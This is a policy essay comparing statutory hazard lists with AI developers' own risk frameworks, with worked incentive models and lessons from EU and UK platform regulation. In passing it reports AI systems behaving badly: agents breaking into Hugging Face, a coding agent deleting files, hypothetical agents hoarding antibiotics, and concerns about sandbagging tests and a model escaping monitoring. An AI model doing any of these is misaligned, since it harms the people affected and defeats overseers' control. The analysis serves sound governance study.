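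Governments have a much stronger claim to name the hazards involving nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary policy on severe risks, moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the group the company tracks most closely. The knowledge needed to make a working bomb is classified, so OpenAI concluded that nobody could fully study this risk outside a classified setting. A company without access to classified information can't write a good test, because it doesn't know which answers would be dangerous. It can train its models to refuse questions about building weapons, as OpenAI does, and ask the US government for help with the rest.

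Weapons laboratories and security agencies, not legislatures, are the parts of government that can help measure hazards. Members of the California Assembly know no more about bomb design than OpenAI does, but they could still name nuclear weapons as a hazard in SB 53 because naming a hazard takes much less knowledge than measuring it.

### How bad is catastrophic?

The two companies have also defined catastrophic outcomes, and both describe much greater harm than California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and states that it isn't adopting any statutory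 definition.

An accident that killed 500 people would exceed California's casualty threshold ten times over but still fall short of both companies' definitions. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, which is sensible, and both companies deal with lesser harms through other policies. But developing AI doesn't give a company expertise in deciding how many deaths should count as a catastrophe.

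Once the law had set a figure, OpenAI used it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses. (SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI leaves them out of this sentence, although it says elsewhere in the document that it manages catastrophic risks as the statute defines them.)

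### What the companies put on their own lists

Readers can use these three documents to compare what a developer chooses to cover with what it covers because a law or code requires it.

| Framework | Purpose | Risks it covers | How the company changes the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Voluntary | Tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Researches nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests, and undermining of safeguards | Applies five criteria, and reviews the list periodically or when it learns something significant |
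| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU code | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Makes a "holistic" assessment from its own research and advice from experts, industry bodies and governments |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Voluntary | Includes known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Updates the policy as it learns more about capabilities and risks |

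The four risks in OpenAI's compliance document are the same four that the EU code names. OpenAI has a procedure for adding others, but it consists of consulting a list of people and then making a judgment, which is much less systematic than checking a drawing of a plant pipe by pipe. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has a periodic review instead.

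The 2025 version is more explicit about which risks make the list. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if its risk meets all five of these criteria, which it based partly on a framework by Meta:

- plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can test for the capability;
- severe: the harm would reach the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars;
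- net new: nobody could have done the same thing, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly stop it.

The medicine model would meet several of the criteria. The route to harm is plausible, OpenAI could measure hoarding in a simulated market, and patients would suffer within days. But it would fail on severity unless thousands of people died or were gravely injured. The chatbot that confirms its users' despair would also fail on severity. It would probably fail the last criterion too, because its 60 deaths are spread over a year and the company could change the model at any time.

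The requirement that a risk be measurable is the strangest of the five. It exists because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't test. But whether a test exists has nothing to do with how dangerous a capability is, and new hazards are the least likely to have one. Although OpenAI reduces the problem by keeping a second list of capabilities that need more research, it still focuses most on the hazards it already knows how to measure.

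One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, its tests cover only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess and because it expects the models to be strongest there. Legislators can name a hazard before there is a test for it, so a statutory list can include dangers that developers find hard to study.

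Developers are much better than legislators at defining a hazard once someone has named it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example of the second condition, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and use it 3 times as efficiently, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

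OpenAI would instead regard self-improvement as critical if AI could do the research of a superhuman scientist, or if a generational improvement in its models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months. Congress could borrow either definition, but its staff would have had trouble writing one.

Legislators have borrowed a good deal from developers. GovAI, a research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI was tracking self-improvement as a category of its own in April 2025, nineteen months before it appeared in the FRONTIER Act. A statutory list is therefore less of an independent check than it looks, because if legislators start from the hazards that developers have already named, the list will tend to have the same gaps.

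### The risk that OpenAI dropped

Developers can drop hazards they once named. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could be dangerously good at changing people's minds, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would continue to forbid political manipulation in its usage rules and to investigate misuse.

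Three months later, the experts who wrote the EU code made harmful manipulation one of their four named risks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also added it to its framework in 2025. So OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the best-informed companies in the world, considered much the same hazard in the same year and made opposite decisions. More knowledge of the models would not have settled the disagreement, because OpenAI's decision depended on how much harm is enough to count.

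OpenAI signed the code, and its compliance framework of May 2026 covers manipulation again, but in less detail than the other three risks. For those three, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability with examples, and estimates how likely and how severe the risks are. On manipulation, it has a paragraph calling its approach "exploratory", and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

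The EU code calls for measurable tiers and estimates for all four named risks. The published document is only a summary, so the full version may contain more. OpenAI also has a fair argument that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release, because an influence campaign needs many accounts and a real audience, and a laboratory has neither. Still, the case suggests what a list can and can't do, since this one forced a developer to put a hazard back into its framework but couldn't make the developer good at assessing it.

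### Two hazards, from first warning to first law

Researchers in the AI industry were the first to identify sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In December 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, but they did not connect this hazard with suicide.

People outside the AI companies drew the link between chatbots and suicide. A Belgian newspaper reported in March 2023 that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and admitted that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. New York passed a law on companion chatbots and suicidal users in May 2025, and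 California followed with SB 243 that October.

The first law came about 29 months after developers' researchers described the tendency, 26 months after the Belgian report and 7 months after the Florida lawsuit. Those intervals suggest that a bereaved parent's lawsuit influenced legislators more than a research paper did. An earlier legal duty to search for hazards might also have helped, since the researchers had found half of this one and a search that included psychiatrists might have found the other half. Experience with social media offered similar warnings. Coglianese and Crum note that a senior Pinterest executive had conceded that the platform was "not safe" when the girl in the London case used it.

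The order of events was very different for cyberattacks. Academics and OpenAI researchers warned in a joint report in 2018 that AI could automate much of the work of attacking computers. OpenAI's first framework tracked the risk from December 2023. California legislators included it in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The first binding duty to assess it came with the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, which began to apply in August 2025. That was more than seven years after the report but only 20 months after OpenAI started tracking the risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eleven months after the rules began to apply.

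OpenAI had described something close to that attack fifteen months before the break-in, so a failure to name the hazard doesn't explain it. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get past the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it, and that the company could then lose the ability to track every other risk.

OpenAI had the model, the logs and the tests, but still misjudged the size of the risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model concerned. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

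OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says this takes additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, and that it needs an approach beyond its existing framework. Someone outside the company with the right to see its evidence and question its estimate might have prevented the mistake, whereas a longer statutory list would not have.

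Two examples can't establish a general rule, and both involve hazards that somebody eventually named. They leave out hazards that developers quietly fixed, which would not have led to a court case, and hazards that nobody has noticed yet. But the two examples illustrate different problems. With self-harm, the knowledge was split between people who understood models and people who understood despair. With cyberattacks, nearly everyone agreed on the hazard, but the developer misjudged how close it was.

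### Who should make each decision

Legislators should decide which outcomes matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and California define catastrophe very differently, and only California's definition came from people voters can remove. Companies can set a higher bar for their internal priorities, but the law shouldn't adopt it just because the companies know more about AI.

Neither developers nor legislators can name all the hazards alone. Developers will find the hazards that come from how a model behaves, as OpenAI did with deleted files, and will usually find them first. Governments know more about weapons, and pharmacists, psychiatrists and customers know more about the settings where people use the models. A statutory list is a reasonable way to make sure developers cover hazards that others already know about, including those that are hard to measure, but it can't replace the developers' own search.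 That search will be much better if outsiders can suggest hazards to look for.

The developer has the model and most of the data, so it has to make the first estimate of how large each risk is, but that estimate shouldn't be final. Anthropic and OpenAI both more or less accept this. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before release.

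Deciding what a company must do about a risk means deciding which safeguards to use and how much danger the public should live with. Choosing safeguards, such as a better filter or a stricter limit on an agent's access, is an engineering problem, and even Anthropic admits it can't yet say in detail which ones future models will need. Britain's legislators set the acceptable level of danger with the words "reasonably practicable" and left engineers to work out the rest, while SB 53 leaves both decisions to the developer.

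## Why might a developer leave a hazard unidentified?

Developers can usually see how a model behaves before anyone else does, but only if they look, and looking can cost them more than it saves. They may leave a hazard out of their assessment because they didn't look for it, looked but missed it, or found it but didn't record it.

The developer of the medicine model might never test multiple copies of the model together, or it might test five when the hoarding starts only with thirty. Or an engineer might watch the simulated hospitals run out of antibiotics, mention it to a manager at lunch and write nothing down. The written assessment would look the same in all three cases, so outsiders would struggle to tell them apart.

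Cost and delay are the main reasons a developer might not look for hazards. A search takes staff and computing power, and it can hold up a release while a competitor launches. Developers also have less reason to search when most of the harm may fall on people they have no dealings with, such as hospital patients. Those that do search can still miss hazards, partly through honest error, since even builders overlook hazards that their industry already knows about. But a hurried team is more likely to rerun last year's tests than to design new ones. Developers also have a reason not to record what they find, because a lawyer could later read the record in court.

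### When it is cheaper not to look

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain hazard. A thorough search costs $2 million and always finds the hazard if it exists. The law requires the developer to fix any hazard it finds. The fix costs $50 million, including the cost of delay, and removes the danger. An unfixed hazard has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs society $10 billion, of which the developer pays $500 million.

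The developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

- if it searches: 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7
- if it doesn't search: 0.1 × 0.05 × 500 = 2.5

On average, the developer saves $4.5 million by not searching. Society's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $50 million, about seven times the cost of searching and fixing. The developer would search voluntarily only if it expected to pay more than $1.4 billion after an accident.

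Removing the duty to fix hazards wouldn't encourage a developer to look for them. If repairing a hazard would cost $50 million, and leaving it would carry a 5% chance of paying $500 million, an expected cost of $25 million, the developer would leave it unrepaired. It would then have no reason to spend $2 million on finding it.

A regulator could penalise the developer for omitting a hazard or for failing to search. To deter the developer, the average penalty for failing to search must exceed $4.5 million, whether or not there was anything to find. A penalty for omitting a hazard can apply only if the hazard exists, which is true one time in ten, so the average penalty in those cases must exceed $45 million. The penalties imposed must be larger still, because the regulator won't detect every violation. If it learns of omitted hazards only through accidents, it catches 5% of them, and the penalty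 must exceed $900 million. If it instead checks one in three developers to see whether they searched, a penalty of just over $13.5 million is enough.

SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation falls short of both figures, even if the state catches every offender. The Attorney General would have to prove five separate violations to pass the lower figure and 46 to pass the higher one. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That would have been enough to deter a failure to search if the state caught more than 45% of offenders. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took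 $500 million of computing power to train, a first penalty could have reached $50 million, just enough to deter an omission that the state was certain to discover.

The results depend heavily on how common the hazard is and how much the repair costs. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected cost of searching | Expected cost of not searching | An omission penalty must exceed | A penalty for not searching must exceed |
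|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | $2.5 million | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| The chance of the hazard is 1%, not 10% | $2.5 million | $0.25 million | $225 million | $2.25 million |
| The repair costs $5 million, not $50 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Zero | Zero |

A developer loses little by finding a hazard that a filter can remove, but much more if the hazard requires retraining the model. When hazards are rare, the penalty for omitting one has to be enormous to make developers search, while a penalty for failing to search can be quite small. Catastrophic hazards are presumably rare, which is a strong argument for penalising the failure to search.

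But if the law requires only that a developer search for hazards, a poor search will satisfy it. Suppose the developer can spend $200,000 on a quick test that finds the hazard, if it exists, only 10% of the time. Its expected cost is then 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 500, or $2.95 million. If the penalty for not searching is $5 million, the developer will choose the quick test over the thorough one and will probably miss the hazard if it exists. The law therefore has to set some standard for the search, such as which methods the developer must use or who must take part.

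A developer that has already found a hazard must spend $50 million if it records it, but faces an expected accident cost of $25 million if it conceals it. To deter concealment, the expected penalty must therefore exceed $25 million. A developer that planned to conceal the hazard would not have paid to search for it, so concealment is most likely with hazards that staff find while testing for something else.

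### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

Economists have studied a similar problem with companies that must publish what they learn about their products. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), Matthews and Postlewaite considered sellers who can test their products for free. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell added a cost of testing and asked whether the public is better off when companies must disclose the results.

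In one model, a company doesn't know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. Buyers bear the harm, so they pay less for a product they think is dangerous. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of a silent company, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never ran a test. If disclosure is compulsory, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested, and a company that tests has to publish bad results as well.

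Suppose a company's profit, in millions of dollars, is (10 − h)²/4, where h is the harm buyers expect. (This is Polinsky and Shavell's formula for a straight-line demand curve, with simple numbers.) Half of all products are safe and half are dangerous. A company earns $25 million if buyers know its product is safe (h = 0) and $9 million if they know it is dangerous (h = 4).

Under compulsory disclosure, buyers expect average harm from an untested product, so h = 2 and the company earns $16 million. If it tests, it earns either $25 million or $9 million, an average of $17 million, so testing raises its expected earnings by $1 million.

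Suppose disclosure is voluntary and 200 of 300 companies test. About 100 find their products safe and announce it. The other 100 stay silent, as do the 100 that didn't test. Buyers therefore expect h = 3 from a silent company, which earns $12.25 million. A company that tests earns either $25 million or $12.25 million, about $18.6 million on average, so the test is worth about $6.4 million. A test that costs $2 million is worthwhile only if the company is allowed to withhold a bad result.

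Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the public can be better off under either rule. Compulsory disclosure reveals everything that companies know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. But when disclosure is voluntary, companies withhold unfavorable findings, so buyers learn only the favorable ones. That may help someone choosing a ladder, but it is of little use to a regulator who wants to know which AI models are dangerous. Their analysis also fits catastrophic risk only loosely, because buyers of an AI model would bear only a small part of the harm and might not pay much less for a dangerous one.

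They argue that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, companies should have to disclose the results, because a duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to regulate testing well. American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. They require mattresses to be exposed to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't require manufacturers to check whether the smoke is toxic. AI regulators would have the same trouble, so a duty to publish test results works best alongside a general duty to search for hazards, which SB 53 lacks.

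Strict liability, which makes a company pay for all the harm it causes however careful it was, also removes the conflict in the model. Buyers no longer care how dangerous a product is, because they will be compensated. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay the full $10 billion would expect to lose $50 million by not searching, so it would spend $7 million instead. Strict liability has this effect only if the developer has $10 billion to pay.

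### Do juries punish companies for studying a risk?

In 1973, a General Motors engineer named Edward Ivey calculated that deaths from fuel fires cost the company $2.40 for each car on the road, valuing each life at $200,000. A speeding driver later hit a Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the six people inside were severely burned. Their lawyers argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 a car. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which punish a company on top of compensating its victims. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, describes this and several similar cases in which a company's own analysis helped persuade a jury that it was at fault.

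Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) tested whether jurors punish a company for the risk analysis itself. Almost 500 jury-eligible people read about a car company that had declined to redesign an electrical system. The redesign would have cost $40 million and prevented ten deaths. Different groups read different versions of the case.

When the company had made no analysis, 85% of the mock jurors favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When it had weighed the costs and benefits, valuing each life at the $800,000 that courts awarded in compensation, jurors were no more likely to punish it, but the median award rose to $3.5 million. In another version, the company used the road safety regulator's figure of $3 million a life. The redesign still cost more than the $30 million at which this valued the ten lives. Jurors were just as willing to punish the company, and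 the median award rose to $10 million. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it.

Viscusi also attributed the results to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the findings but doubts that explanation. Everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, including those who read that the company had made no analysis. MacCoun suggests that jurors may instead object to weighing lives against money. If so, they are expressing a moral view, and legislators would have less reason to shield companies from it.

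The experiment gives developers only a limited reason to avoid analysis. Jurors punished the company in most cases even when it had made no analysis. In every version, the company had declined to make the car safer, so the results don't show that juries would punish a company that found a hazard and fixed it. But a developer doesn't know what a repair will cost when it begins looking for hazards, so a cautious lawyer might still prefer that it not put the question in writing.

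GM later discouraged staff from naming hazards in its documents. One memo told them to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "Titanic". GM officials classed a faulty ignition switch, which could cut a car's power and stop its airbags from inflating, as a matter of customer convenience. In 2007, GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it didn't begin one until 2014. By then, the switch had caused 13 deaths by GM's count. The regulator fined GM $35 million, the maximum, for failing to report the defect. This was about a third of the estimated cost of the recall. Viscusi thinks that fear of lawsuits helped to create this culture, but acknowledges that nobody has established the link.

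Viscusi wants legal protection for companies that analyse risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws a nearly opposite lesson from the same fear. It argues that where the law doesn't require documentation, developers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger. If they have to keep records that courts and the public can examine, they have a reason to take more care. Requiring records is the better starting point for frontier AI, because a company can't escape the requirement by not looking for hazards. But someone must check that the records are complete, or engineers will avoid putting the worst results in writing. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to log everything their tests reveal.

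### Why narrow promises are safer

A developer that must obey its own framework also has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model by having at least 50 copies of it trade in 1,000 simulated markets. Another promises to assess emerging risks by appropriate methods. If the first developer runs 900 simulations, it has broken SB 53. The second could run ten and probably avoid a penalty, because the Attorney General would have to prove that ten was inappropriate. Critics who accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the company's written commitment to specific safeguards.

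A developer has an incentive to limit its framework to the risks listed in statute. If it promises to search for others, it takes on a duty that its competitors don't have, and must publicly justify dropping it later. SB 53 does little to counter this, since it sets no minimum standard for frameworks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* describes the result as "disclosure of intentions".

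Raising the penalty for breaking a framework could lead companies to write vaguer ones. A company might risk a $1 million penalty to make a precise promise that helps its reputation, but if the penalty were $100 million, its lawyers would remove every number they could. Annual audits like those in Illinois have a similar effect, because the auditor checks the company against its own promises. Legislators can avoid this by setting minimum requirements for the hazard search, so that a company can't reduce its duties by writing less.

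It is hard to tell whether companies have acted on this incentive. OpenAI dropped its commitment to search for "unknown unknowns" in April 2025, but five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic withdrew a major promise after the law passed, but gave competition as its reason.

### What pushes developers to look and to tell

Reputation gives developers some reason to search for hazards, since an accident could drive away customers as well as make the developer liable for damages. This incentive is strongest for hazards that customers notice, such as a coding agent that deletes their files. But concern for reputation can also discourage developers from recording the hazards they find, because a developer that announces a new hazard may look more dangerous than a competitor that never looked for it.

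An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that hasn't searched for hazards, and the insurer's engineers might notice if a search was poor. But insurers care only about what they might have to pay. In the worked example, an insurer that covers the developer's $500 million loss expects to pay $2.5 million if nobody has searched the model. It therefore can't offer a discount of more than $2.5 million, while the developer would have to spend $7 million on searching and fixing. Insurance would solve the problem only if legislators made developers liable for much more of the harm.

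Whistleblowers are most useful when a company has found a hazard and not recorded it. They can also reveal that a company skipped a search it had promised, but they can't report a hazard that everyone missed. SB 53's special protection covers only staff who work on critical safety risks, so a salesperson who heard from wholesalers that their agents were hoarding antibiotics would not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, which matters if a developer hires outside specialists to test its models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had weakened the safeguards.

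The protection is fairly strong for the employees it does cover. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

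Incident reports are the best remedy when a developer looks for hazards and misses some, because they reveal what a reasonable search did not. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, which could alert other developers to the same problem. But legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so many near misses will go unreported. Developers also have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time.

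Protection for good-faith disclosure mainly affects whether developers record hazards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants argued that companies may have strong reasons to suppress information unless a safe harbour shields them from liability for what they report. The participants also suggested giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements gives some protection to a developer that honestly underestimates a hazard, but it doesn't stop a victim's lawyer from using the developer's analysis in court.

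A broader safe harbour that covered every risk analysis could let a developer find a hazard, do nothing and keep the evidence from a jury. Legislators could instead protect only developers that report a hazard promptly and act on it. The developer in the worked example would still face the $50 million repair, however, so a safe harbour would do little to persuade a developer that avoids looking for hazards because it might have to fix them.

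### Keeping a hazard off the list

A statutory list makes it hard for a developer to claim that it never thought of a hazard, but companies can lobby to keep the hazard off the list. In the worked example, a developer saves $4.5 million per model if it has no duty to search. Ten developers with five models each would save $225 million, so they could afford a lot of lobbying.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, added the exemption for publicly available information, and cut the maximum penalty. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The committee didn't say who had asked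 for each change, and some of the exemptions may be sensible drafting.

The public can at least see when lobbyists keep a hazard off the statutory list. The committee published the changes and named the bill's opponents, whereas nobody publishes the tests that a developer decided not to run. But that omission applies to every developer, while other developers can still find a hazard that one fails to look for.

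## What happened when online platforms had to assess their own risks?

Since August 2023, the largest online platforms in the European Union have had a legal duty to find the risks of their own services. They face most of the same temptations as AI developers. They change their products constantly, hold nearly all the data about them, and compete with companies that might look less carefully for risks. Platforms are a closer comparison than oil companies or builders, and some of the companies are the same. Google runs YouTube and also develops frontier models, and X has a built-in chatbot, Grok. The European Commission has also put ChatGPT under these rules, bringing the number of designated companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

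### The duty under the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Each must "diligently" identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of its service. The AI Act uses the same term but defines it differently. In the DSA, systemic risks fall into four categories:

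- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

Legislators therefore chose the outcomes in broad terms and left companies to find the hazards. They also listed parts of a platform that each company must consider, including its recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees), moderation, advertising and use of data. The list works a little like the guide words in a HAZOP, although companies don't have to work through every combination.

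A platform must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. The platform pays an independent auditor to check every year whether it has complied. This auditor has a stronger position than one in Illinois because it checks the platform against the law as well as the platform's own promises.

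Platforms publish their assessments and audits slowly and with confidential passages removed. The first assessments dated from August 2023, but platforms did not publish them until November 2024.

### Ofcom's starting list

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers far more companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimates that there are more than 100,000. Many are small and have no safety staff. Each service must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people will use it for illegal purposes or come across illegal content, and must assess the risk again before any significant change. The phrase "suitable and sufficient" also appears in Britain's workplace regulations.

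Before companies assess their own risks, the Act requires Ofcom to assess risks across the whole industry and publish a register of them. Parliament had named more than 130 priority offences, which Ofcom sorted into 17 kinds, such as terrorism, fraud and grooming. For each kind, the register sets out how the harm happens online and which features of a service make it more likely. Ofcom also condenses the register into "risk profiles", which companies must take into account.

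Suppose two people run a chess app that lets players send private messages. It might never occur to them that an adult could use it to groom a child. The risk profile lists private messaging as a feature that raises that risk. They must then rate each of the 17 kinds of harm as high, medium, low or negligible, using evidence about their own app, such as complaints from players.

Some American chemical companies hadn't consulted the published literature on their own hazards. If a regulator collects that literature in a register and makes companies respond to it, they can't use ignorance of it as an excuse. The register doesn't help much with hazards that nobody has published research on.

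The Act's rules on children go further. Parliament named the main kinds of legal but harmful content, such as material that encourages suicide or eating disorders. It then required services to look for any other kind that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Ofcom's register gives two examples of these other kinds, material that promotes hopelessness and material that shames people for their bodies. Services must also tell Ofcom which kinds they find and how common they are. This is Draft C with a reporting duty added, which is useful because Ofcom can add one company's discovery to every company's starting list.

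In March 2025 Ofcom began collecting risk assessments from large services and from small ones it considered risky. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000, with a further daily penalty, for ignoring formal requests, including one for a copy of its risk assessment. Only the largest British services will have to publish even a summary of their assessments, so outsiders can't compare them as they can in the EU.

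### What the platforms wrote

The first European risk reports were long and disappointing. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed them in 2025 complained that platforms had written mostly about what their users post, and much less about how their own design spreads it. The coalition also found few measurements of whether the safeguards worked.

Later reports covered more hazards. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies had treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 and by 2026 were considering it under every kind of harm. Google added the risks of people turning to AI while thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. This improvement shows that companies required to assess their risks every year can identify new hazards without an amendment to the law. But it came three years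 after a Belgian newspaper linked a man's suicide to a chatbot, so people outside the industry had already described the danger.

Guidance from officials also changed what companies looked for. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Snapchat added two risks directly related to the guidelines: children under 13 getting onto the platform, and criminals recruiting children there. Ofcom's register is based on the same idea, that companies are better at finding risks when someone tells them where to start.

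The numbers in these reports are often hard to use. TikTok disclosed that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. It would be about 95% if TikTok carried 80 million such videos, but only 10% if it carried 757 million. Readers would have the same problem if an AI developer reported how many dangerous requests its filter had blocked without estimating how many got through.

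Auditors have sometimes contradicted a company. Pornhub refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refused after both audits, so an adverse opinion alone evidently isn't always enough to make a company change its practices.

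### Temu and the borrowed assessment

Four cases show what the Commission does when it thinks an assessment is inadequate. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

| Company and subject | Investigation opened | Preliminary finding on the assessment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine in May 2026 |
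| TikTok, addictive design and "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | February and November 2026 | No final decision |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | No final decision |
| X, the Grok chatbot | January 2026 | None | Investigation open |

The Chinese-owned online marketplace Temu based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also found that Temu had seriously underestimated how often its customers would encounter illegal goods, and had not properly examined whether its recommendations, or the influencers it pays to promote products, made those goods spread further.

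To prove the second point, the Commission hired a testing organisation to buy products on Temu as an ordinary customer would. A "very high percentage" of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks, such as choking on small parts. Customs and market surveillance authorities supplied more data. Consumer groups had complained about Temu in May 2024, and Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that the complaint helped to trigger the investigation. In February 2025 the groups published their own tests, in which some toys contained up to 240 times the permitted amount of phthalates, a group of chemicals that may damage the reproductive system.

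The Commission's fine against Temu is the best evidence so far that a regulator can enforce a duty to look for hazards. The Commission punished Temu for assessing its risks badly, which it called "a particularly serious infringement", and left the question of whether Temu had done enough about illegal goods to a separate case. It didn't have to wait for a product to cause harm or prove what Temu's managers knew. The fine was at least 200 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

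AI developers could easily make Temu's first mistake by filling a long document with risks from published catalogues without learning anything about their own models. If AI laws adopted the standard in the Temu decision, that document would fail however many risks it listed.

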